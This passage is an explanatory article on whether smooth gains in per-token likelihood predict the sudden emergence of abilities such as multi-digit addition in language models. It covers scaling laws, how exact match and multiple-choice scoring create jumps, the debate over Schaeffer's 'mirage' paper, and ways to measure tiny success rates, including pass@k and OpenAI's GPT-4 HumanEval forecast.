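# Does per-token likelihood foreshadow the sudden emergence of abilities in language models?

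## What do "emergence" and "per-token likelihood" mean?

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and through the early 2020s they improved them mostly by making them bigger and using more text. Average prediction quality improved with size so steadily that a short formula could forecast it. But some specific abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, were missing from all the smaller models in a series and appeared only in the largest. Researchers called these abilities emergent. Whether the steady improvement in prediction foreshadows the sudden appearance of an ability depends on exactly what researchers measure in each case.

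### Tokens and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in a text, they assigned each of these tokens a probability of coming next, and the probabilities added up to 1. Per-token likelihood is the probability assigned to the correct next token.

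To write an answer, the model draws a token from this distribution (or simply takes the most probable one), appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, in which each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Long products of numbers below 1 shrink fast, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of a per-token likelihood is the log-probability, and it is always zero or negative. Flip the sign, average over all T tokens in a test text, and the result is the loss, also known as cross-entropy:

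$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token probability 1 would have a loss of 0, while one that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The typical likelihood of a correct token (the geometric mean) is $e^{-L}$, so a loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a likelihood of about 0.10. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that can be changed, to reduce this loss.

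### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss on text kept out of training. With enough data, the points fell along a power law in the number of parameters N:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

A 1.5-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 2.3 nats, and one ten times larger has a loss of 1.9, which raises the typical likelihood from 0.10 to 0.14. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times more parameters. It explains that the law is useful despite its small exponent because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can use cheap small models to forecast the loss of an expensive large one.

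Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. For each token, training uses two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, so compute is roughly 6ND for N parameters and D training tokens.

These laws are fitted curves, and the results depend on which formula is fitted. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and many later fits add a constant for this irreducible loss. The best known, named after the Chinchilla model, is $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, where E is the irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving E out leads to badly underestimated exponents, and that the Chinchilla formula itself often fits worse than standard machine-learning regression.

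A scaling law of this kind also describes an average over all the test text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare it to seasonal temperatures, which are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Three-digit sums make up a tiny share of what people write, so the likelihood of their answers could rise sharply and hardly change the overall loss. It therefore helps to distinguish the likelihood of tokens in general text, for which the laws are well established, from the likelihood of the correct answer to one particular task.

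### One answer, four scores

The answer to "What is 556 plus 497?" is 1053. Suppose a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits this answer into "10" and "53". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a model gives "10" a probability of 0.6, and then gives "53" a probability of 0.3 and "43" a probability of 0.5. The wrong answer, 1043, results from forgetting to carry a 1. The model's probability is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for 1053 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for 1043.

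A multiple-choice version of the question could add two more wrong options, 953 and 1153, each with a probability of 0.06. The four options would then have a total probability of 0.60, with the rest spread over answers not on the list. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which discards the unlisted answers and divides each option's probability by the total for the listed options. This gives 0.30 for 1053, 0.50 for 1043 and 0.10 for each of the others.

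| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | ln 0.6 + ln 0.3 | −1.71 |
| Exact match (1 if the written answer is entirely right, otherwise 0) | the model writes its most probable tokens, "10" and "43" | 0 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (1 if the correct option has the highest probability, otherwise 0) | 0.30 is less than 0.50 | 0 |
| Brier score (squared distance from the right answer, lower is better) | (1 − 0.30)² + 0.50² + 0.10² + 0.10² | 0.76 |

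The log-probability of −1.71 is a loss of 0.86 nats per token. This loss depends only on the probabilities of the correct tokens, while the Brier score and multiple-choice accuracy also depend on how much probability the wrong options get. Guessing evenly among the four options would give a Brier score of 0.75, and this model does very slightly worse because it puts half its probability on the missing-carry answer. If the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would write 1053 and score an exact match about 18 times in 100. When it always picks the most probable token, it scores 0, the same as a model that gave 1053 a one-in-a-million chance.

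### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. As scale increases, scores stay near the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climb well above that level, so extending the flat part of the curve would not predict the climb. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the most used definition in the academic literature and refers readers to Wei's catalogue of 137 such abilities.

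Three-digit addition is the standard example of emergence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's eight GPT-3 models, tested each model on 2,000 random problems. The prompts included some solved examples, and only exactly right answers counted. The 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 0.9% of the problems, the 13-billion one 8.4% and the 175-billion one 80.4%. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose earlier, reaching 56% at 13 billion parameters, while the largest model solved only about a quarter of the four-digit problems.

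The floor is the score a model gets without the ability. It is zero for written sums and 25% for four-option questions. Ganguli and colleagues describe a similar pattern on four-option questions in Gopher, a DeepMind series of models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, every Gopher model under 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. The point of emergence is where a score first rises clearly above the floor, and deciding what counts as "clearly" takes some judgement. Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, based on that 8% score, and of four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion.

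They also warn against treating such a point as a fixed property of the ability. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 137 billion scored near chance, the later PaLM model did better than chance with 62 billion parameters and less compute. Better data may be the reason, but nobody has run the experiment needed to find out.

Some scientists object to the definition altogether. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that other authors use "emergent" for anything a model can do without explicit training in it. As complex-systems researchers, they want evidence that the network has reorganised internally into something with a simpler description, which no benchmark curve can provide. That demand is reasonable for deciding what emergence is, but forecasting when a score will start to rise requires only the weaker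 definition.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

Wei's definition of emergence combines two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the score rises from floor to high over a short range of scale, and unpredictability means that nobody could say beforehand where that range would be. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) separates the two properties and attributes both to the choice of scoring rule.

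A sharp curve can still be predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth S-curve looks like a step when it is drawn from only five models spread over several orders of magnitude. With many more models, the paper could often predict where the rise would occur using only models that scored slightly above chance.

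One failed prediction concerned Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on it, while guessing would score 50% on average. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a two-directional model of similar size. PaLM, another one-directional model, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times GPT-3's compute, so more scale was enough without a change of direction.

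For anyone who wants a warning, the problem with emergence is its unpredictability. Even a vertical jump in scores could be anticipated if some other measurement changed first. Per-token likelihood is a candidate because Wei and colleagues saw it change first. On six emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores were still at the floor, although this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

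### Across models and within one run

In the addition example, each point is a separate model and the horizontal axis is scale. Such evidence is inherently limited. GPT-3's two largest models differ thirteenfold in size with none in between, and it is seldom practical to repeat such an expensive training run to see how much of the result was due to chance.

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is being trained. Ganguli and colleagues mention this in a footnote about small algorithmic tasks, where it is called grokking. The evidence here can be much denser, because developers save checkpoints (copies of the model partway through training) and an evaluator can score all of them. With small models, researchers can also repeat the run with different seeds (the random numbers that set the starting weights or the data order) and see how much the moment of emergence shifts.

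The two kinds of emergence are probably related. On the tasks in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), larger models needed fewer training steps on average before an ability appeared. If every model in a series trains for the same number of steps, the small ones may stop before the ability appears, and a jump during training will then look like a jump across model sizes. But a signal that appears shortly before an ability in one training run might be useless for predicting the abilities of a model a hundred times larger, so results about training time need to be checked across model sizes, and vice versa.

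Many of the benchmarks in this literature are now largely solved. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), for example, reports that open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters score at least 98.5% on simple addition. Researchers still use these benchmarks because they can test claims about them on public families of checkpoints. Pythia, one such family, has eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with training checkpoints for each, so it covers both model size and training time.

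### What counts as a warning

Lead time is the gap between a warning and the point of emergence. Within a training run, the natural unit is training steps. A signal at step 4,000 for an ability that appears at step 5,000 gives a lead of 1,000 steps. Across scales, lead time is a ratio of compute. If a model trained with 10²² operations shows the signal and the ability appears at 10²³, the lead is a factor of ten. The equivalent in months depends on how fast developers scale up. If they increase compute fourfold per year, a factor of ten takes about twenty months.

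A signal can detect a failure accurately without giving useful warning of it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, language models that get stuck in loops while writing. It uses probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to raise alarms. On a Mistral model, the probes raised an alarm for 99% of the failing responses, but they gave no useful warning because they flagged tokens just before a loop no more often than tokens well ahead of it.

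A warning also has to be about a particular ability. Overall loss falls before nearly every ability a model gains in training, so we can't use it alone to predict whether the model will learn arithmetic or Persian question answering next.

A warning must also rarely be false. A rule that gives a warning at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time, but it gives a false alarm on every run where the ability never appears. Counting false alarms requires such runs, and ordinary training does not reliably produce them. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) created 18 by removing the relevant data or changing the architecture so that the model could not acquire the ability. For forecasts across model scales, there is no comparable method for the largest models, and the next model may succeed on a benchmark that every existing model fails. For example, grading forecasts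 for Word in Context right after GPT-3 would have counted a correct warning as a false alarm.

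## Can smooth gains in likelihood produce a sudden jump in a score?

Smooth gains in likelihood can produce a sudden jump in a score if the score requires many tokens to be right at the same time. A model can get steadily better at every token for a long time while almost none of its complete answers are right, and then most of them become right over a fairly short stretch. Schaeffer and colleagues built their 2023 paper on this effect, and it won a paper award at NeurIPS. Their basic arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to say how much of the suddenness in real benchmark curves it explains, and whether anyone could have used it to predict a jump.

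### From loss to exact match

The argument starts with a scaling law. Take the tokens of the correct answers to some task, and suppose that the loss on them falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. Write ℓ for the loss per token, with constants c and a:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The typical likelihood of a correct token, $p = e^{-\ell}$, then climbs smoothly towards 1 as the loss shrinks. Now let the answer be L tokens long, and let the score be exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a completely right answer is

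$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\ell}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Likelihood per token (p) | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32.

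The third column approximates a different score, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the expected distance is L(1 − p). Each of those two equal gains in p reduces it by two tokens, so the curve has no jump.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also jump, for a reason unrelated to answer length. With two options, a model scores 0 on a question if it gives the correct option a probability of 0.45 and 1 if it gives it 0.55, while the Brier score only falls from 0.61 to 0.41. If a benchmark's questions were all equally hard, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% as the probability models gave the correct option passed 0.5. Real questions vary in difficulty, so accuracy rises more gradually.

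Schaeffer and colleagues add two further causes, small test sets and a shortage of large models. The size of the test set determines the resolution, which is the smallest success probability that can be distinguished from zero. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 200-question test about 82% of the time, and on a graph it will then look the same as a model with no ability. If a model family has only one or two large models, the whole rise in score can fall between two neighbouring points on the graph.

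### What happened when they changed the score

Schaeffer and his co-authors first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. For answers four or five digits long, exact-match accuracy jumped suddenly as models got larger, but the improvement looked smooth when they rescored the same outputs with token edit distance. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than expected by chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

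The larger test sets are good evidence that the small models' true accuracy was above zero. The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker because it comes from four models. None of them has between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the range where most of the rise in three-digit addition had happened, and almost any score will look smooth across a range with no measurements.

Berti and colleagues also object that the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths, and that the graphs for the larger test sets have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability, because a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from the right answer but off by 7,000. Edit distance is also a flawed way to track progress because it improves when a model merely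 learns to write answers of the right length, which is little evidence of whether it will learn to carry.

The second test covered BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Schaeffer and his co-authors could not query most of the models behind its published results, so they checked which scoring rules the jumps appeared under. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of a task and a model family, it should appear under every reasonable rule. For each combination of task, rule and model family, they divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the median change from one model to the next. At most 5 of 39 rules showed possible emergence. They also found that over 92% of the cases in Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities used either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

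That 92% would be less impressive if BIG-Bench used those two rules for most of its tasks anyway. According to Berti and colleagues, the threshold on the emergence index for calling a case emergent was 100. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which has an index of 8.5. If the first three scores were 5%, 5.1% and 5.2%, the same final score would give an index of about 850. So the index is high mostly when the early scores are nearly flat, and it can miss a big jump that follows a little early progress.

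Schaeffer and colleagues also make the fair point that a few combinations of task, scoring rule and model family will show a jump by luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which makes some 90,000 combinations (the paper gives a million).

In a third test, the group rescored LaMDA's outputs, which were public. They took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy jumped and computed the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. This is the paper's most direct comparison for multiple-choice questions, but it is small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, one of which did not look emergent to them even under multiple-choice accuracy.

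Finally, the group deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff stayed flat and then rose sharply. In another experiment, transformers (the type of network behind language models) labelled sequences of up to five handwritten characters, and a sequence counted as correct only if every label was right. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, while accuracy on longer sequences seemed to emerge suddenly. These experiments show that the choice of score is enough to create a jump, but not that it created the ones in language models.

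### Errors that come together

Multiplying the likelihoods of an answer's tokens gives its exact probability. Replacing those likelihoods with a single average p, across tokens and across questions, makes the result approximate. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true, and in an appendix that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false".

How sharply exact match rises depends heavily on whether token errors are correlated. Suppose a model gets either every token of a ten-token answer right or every token wrong. If it gets 70% of the answers right, its token accuracy is 70% at every position, and its exact match is also 70%. With independent errors, the same token accuracy would give an exact match of only 2.8%. When errors are perfectly correlated, exact match rises at the same rate as token accuracy, so the scoring rule does not amplify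 the improvement.

Real tasks fall somewhere in between. Suppose half the questions are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.4. Average token accuracy is again 0.7, but exact match is 50%. If every answer instead contained exactly three wrong tokens, exact match would be zero. An average token accuracy of 0.7 can therefore occur with any exact-match score from 0 to 70%. An evaluator needs the likelihoods for each question to narrow that range.

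Tests of more recent models also provide direct evidence against independence. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models tasks that repeat one operation many times. The simplest was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were long additions and products of strings of operators from quantum mechanics. The models had no calculators or code, and usually faced 100 problems at each length. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy would decay exponentially with length. The data ruled this out in all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high at short lengths and then fell faster than an exponential, at lengths from 7 to 344 steps.

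This experiment varied task length while holding the model fixed, so it provides no direct evidence about jumps across model sizes. It also counted letters and digits rather than tokens. But it does mean that an error rate measured on short answers will be too low for long ones, and that the geometric decay Schaeffer found over one to five tokens should not be extrapolated to hundreds.

### How wide the jump should be

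Even if we grant independence, the formula puts a limit on how sudden a jump can be. To see it, write the loss per token as a power law in compute, $\ell = A\,C^{-a}$, so that

$$\text{exact match} = e^{-L A C^{-a}}, \qquad -\ln(\text{exact match}) = L A C^{-a}$$

At 1% exact match the left side of the second equation is ln 100, or 4.61. At 50% it is ln 2, or 0.69. The total loss on the answer therefore has to shrink by a factor of 6.64. Loss shrinks as $C^{-a}$, so compute has to grow by

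$$\frac{C_{50\%}}{C_{1\%}} = \left(\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/a} = 6.64^{1/a}$$

The length L has cancelled out, but it still affects where the jump happens. Doubling the length of the answer multiplies the compute needed for any given score by $2^{1/a}$. On a logarithmic compute axis, which researchers nearly always use for these curves, a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape.

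| Exponent a | Growth in compute from 1% to 50% | Shift if the answer is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170 million times | 1,024 times |
| 0.25 | 1,950 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 44 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 6.6 times | 2 times |

This seems to contradict a common version of the argument. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), for instance, says that longer chains of steps produce sharper thresholds. The two claims differ mostly in what they put on the horizontal axis and what curve they assume for p. When exact match is plotted against p, longer answers do give a sharper rise. A ten-token answer goes from 1% to 50% exact match as p rises from 0.63 to 0.93, and a hundred-token answer does so as p rises from 0.955 to 0.993. But under a power law, both increases in p take the same number of doublings of compute.

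The result changes somewhat if p follows an S-shaped logistic curve on the logarithmic axis. Going from 1% to 50% then takes a factor of $99^{1/a}$ for a one-token answer and $8.1^{1/a}$ for a ten-token one. Longer answers do sharpen the rise in this case, but the factor can't fall below a limit, which is again $6.64^{1/a}$.

The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on the exponent, and the exponents for general text are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for loss against parameter count. With that value, a model 100 times larger would lift exact match from 1% to only about 4%, too small a gain to call emergence. Fits that allow for irreducible loss give steeper exponents, and a particular task can have a steeper scaling law than general text. Still, if a score climbs from the floor to 80% within a factor of 26 in size, the loss on those answers must be falling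 far faster than the familiar scaling law predicts for ordinary text.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if each token's loss falls as a power law in compute, the many steps of a reasoning problem spread the jump in score over a wider range of compute, unless every step improves at the same rate. The easy steps improve quickly and stop contributing errors, so further gains depend on the slowest step. For example, suppose an answer has two tokens, with exponents of 1 and 0.25, that contribute equally to the loss when exact match is 1%. Raising exact match to 50% then takes about 135 times more compute. It would take 21 times more if both tokens had the average exponent, 0.625.

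GPT-3's results on three-digit addition allow a rough check of this idea. If one power law governed the likelihoods, the negative logarithm of accuracy would fall with a single exponent from the smallest model to the largest. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports an accuracy of 0.15% for the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. The exponent is about 0.08 between that model and the 6.7-billion-parameter one, but about 0.94 between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The exponent for two-digit addition also rises. It is about 0.15 up to 6.7 billion parameters and about 1.9 between 6.7 and 13 billion.

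These numbers call for some caution. An accuracy of 0.15% is three right answers out of 2,000, although even a threefold error would barely change the first exponent. The scores also average over questions of different difficulty. And the formula describes sampled answers, whereas always choosing the most probable token adds a threshold at which many similar questions could switch from wrong to right together. But these effects seem unlikely to explain a more than tenfold change in the exponent, and exact match alone does not produce one. Some part of the models' ability to add probably started to improve faster at around 7 billion parameters.

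Hu and colleagues saw bends of this kind in a cleaner setting. They trained their own models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used repeated sampling to measure very small success rates. On 5 of 8 tasks that asked for unusual patterns, such as rewriting dates in an odd format, success rates rose faster with scale than the single power law allows. They suggest that a network contains more than one circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation) able to do the task. A circuit that improves quickly with scale can start out worse than one that improves slowly, and the curve steepens when the faster one overtakes it. A two-circuit formula fit their data better than the single power law, but they call their validation of the idea superficial, since they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

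The scoring rule may still be part of the cause. It probably explains why small models look completely unable to do a task, and on multiple-choice questions, giving credit only when the correct option ranks first can make the score rise much more sharply. But it is not the only cause, since jumps have also remained after a switch to continuous scores, on MMLU in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and across training seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

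### Does partial credit matter?

A year before the 2023 paper, Wei and colleagues raised the idea that exact match hides gradual progress, but called it "at best an incomplete explanation". They pointed out that many emergent tasks were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and that a jump in final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above random. Schaeffer's account of multiple-choice accuracy answers the first objection, because a classification score has a threshold even when the answer is one token long. The second objection still stands, because a power law for the loss on each step assumes the improvement that Wei wanted explained.

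Jason Wei later replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that although 37 is perhaps closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit is arbitrary and does not help the person asking. For many tasks, a score that gives no partial credit measures what people want, so a jump in it matters. Hu and colleagues similarly object to Schaeffer's argument because a smooth curve for another score does not explain why exact match rose suddenly, though they accept his point about resolution.

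This objection is right about usefulness but goes too far about explanation. The formula $p^L$ links the smoothly changing per-token probability to exact match, so under its assumptions it explains why exact match stays near zero for so long. Merely switching to edit distance explains much less. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best score depends on what people prefer, and say they know of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds too.

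Wei also responds to the complaint that a logarithmic axis creates the jumps. He says the axis matches how people build models, because developers scale them by multiples, and PaLM's three sizes are about eight times apart. When he redrew one of his graphs on a linear axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Another complaint is that a dense enough series of models would show a continuous rise. Wei says this is reasonable in theory, but in practice nobody has such a series, and extending the flat part of the curve would still fail to predict the rise.

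In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. This matches Schaeffer's argument, but Barak does not conclude that emergent abilities are all a mirage. Many real tasks, especially ones that need reasoning, consist of a series of hurdles, and failing at one can ruin the whole attempt. A more lenient scoring rule would not remove these hurdles, because they are part of the task.

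More importantly, Barak argues that we often do not know what the hurdles are. An addition problem splits into digits, but nobody may know how to divide a long proof or a large program into simpler, predictable parts until a model has already succeeded. He argues that we might then predict a future model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

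### Explaining a jump and predicting one

Schaeffer's public claims in 2023 went further than his experiments. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they said it is possibly responsible for some of them, and added that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

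The softer wording fits the evidence better, and the difference matters for predicting jumps. The experiments rescored existing models from both sides of a jump and showed that performance rises more gradually under another metric. To predict a jump, someone would have to use only the models below it to estimate a larger model's loss on the correct answers, then convert that loss into a score. Wei describes this two-step forecast in his reply and calls it an open question. He would consider a smooth substitute metric that made the forecast possible very significant, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one, and his own group's loss measurements had not provided it.

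Even if the power law holds perfectly, a small error in its exponent can change such forecasts a lot. Suppose a model has an exact match of 0.01%, so its total loss on a typical answer is 9.2 nats. To reach 50%, that loss has to fall by a factor of 13.3. This takes 177 times as much compute if the exponent is 0.5, 75 times as much if it is 0.6, and about 640 times as much if it is 0.4. If developers quadruple their compute every year, the jump could take anywhere from three years to nearly five.

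The law may well not hold, as GPT-3's addition scores illustrate. Fitting it to the smallest model and the 6.7-billion-parameter one gives a forecast of about 3% accuracy at 175 billion parameters, but the actual figure was 80.4%. Fitting it to the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models gives 82%. However, accuracy at 13 billion parameters was already 8.4%, so this closer forecast would have come after the ability had begun to emerge.

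## How can progress be measured while a benchmark still reads zero?

To predict a jump before it begins, an evaluator has to detect improvement among models that still score zero. This requires either collecting far more answers or examining the probabilities the models assign to answers.

### What a zero rules out

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering any question on a test correctly, and it answers 100 questions once each. The chance that every answer is wrong is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases, it will almost always get one answer right and score 1%, which is a hundred times its true rate. 100 answers are too few to measure a rate this low.

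If n independent tries all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a hundred failures rule out only rates above 3%. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, it takes about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about a million to measure the rate to within roughly 10%. A series of models could therefore improve a hundredfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and every model would most likely still score zero on a 100-question test.

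### More questions, more samples or a known answer

The most direct remedy is to test the model on more questions. Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for GPT-3's arithmetic because a short program can produce any number of problems and check the answers. Most benchmarks are harder to extend. HumanEval, a test of programming ability, has only 164 problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote them all by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems were public.

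Another remedy is to have the model answer each question many times. Sampling 300 answers to each of 100 questions can detect an average success rate above zero about as well as sampling single answers to 30,000 questions. Repeated answers also give a success rate for each question, though they provide no information about questions outside the test. Repetition only helps if the model samples its tokens at random, because a model that always picks the most probable token will write the same wrong answer every time. Repeated sampling therefore measures something slightly different from the usual benchmark score.

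Chen and colleagues score repeated answers with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On HumanEval, "correct" means that the program passes all of a problem's unit tests, which are small automatic checks. If a single answer succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a success rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes a pass@10,000 of 63%. Putting a measured success rate into this formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k samples would include a correct one:

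$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in 200 samples, this estimator gives a pass@100 of 50%, while the simple formula gives 39%. Codex, a GPT model with further training on code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. But some general GPT models stayed near zero even with 100 samples, which were still too few to measure their progress.

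A third remedy is to give the model a reference solution, which is a correct worked answer from a person or a stronger model, and record the probability the model assigns to each token. The model doesn't write an answer of its own. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that this takes a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network), whereas writing a 500-token answer takes about 500 sequential passes. Resolution is no longer a problem, because a probability of one in a billion is as easy to read as one in two.

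The probability of a reference solution is only a lower bound on the success rate, because it covers one particular text. For a short answer like 1053, the two are nearly equal. But many different programs can solve the same problem. A 200-token reference program with a typical likelihood of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion, even if the model passes the tests one time in ten with programs of its own. Hu and colleagues add that even one short answer can correspond to several token sequences. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, can produce "123" from one, two or three tokens.

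| Remedy | What it estimates | Cost of detecting a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Average success on questions of this kind | About 30,000 questions, answered once each |
| More samples | Success on the existing questions when the model samples | About 30,000 answers and an automatic checker |
| Scoring a reference solution | Probability of one correct text | One forward pass per question |

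Evaluators can reduce the number of samples they need by concentrating on the hardest questions. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) always draw the next sample from the question with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. They then fit a curve to the spread of difficulty across questions and use it to predict pass@k for many more attempts than they made. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. But they checked the forecasts against 10,000 real samples per question, so they could not test rates below 1 in 10,000. For a question with no successes at all, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

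*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests importance sampling as a way around this limit. The method draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then reweights each observation to correct for the change. It can work for events too rare for plain sampling to find, but the tests targeted single output tokens, which are much simpler than programs with many correct versions.

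### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The first prominent forecast of pass rates came from OpenAI. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers registered predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval results before training had finished, based on models with up to 1,000 times less compute. They used the formula

$$-\operatorname{mean}_{P}\big[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

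where C is compute, P is a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. (This k is an exponent and has nothing to do with the k in pass@k.)

Hard problems have a lot of influence because the formula averages logarithms. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45%, but averaging the logarithms gives a typical rate of 3%. A problem with a measured pass rate of zero can't be included, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model had solved at least once within a large sampling budget. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and divided the other 149 into six groups by difficulty.

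The published graph shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. Most of the other forecasts were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

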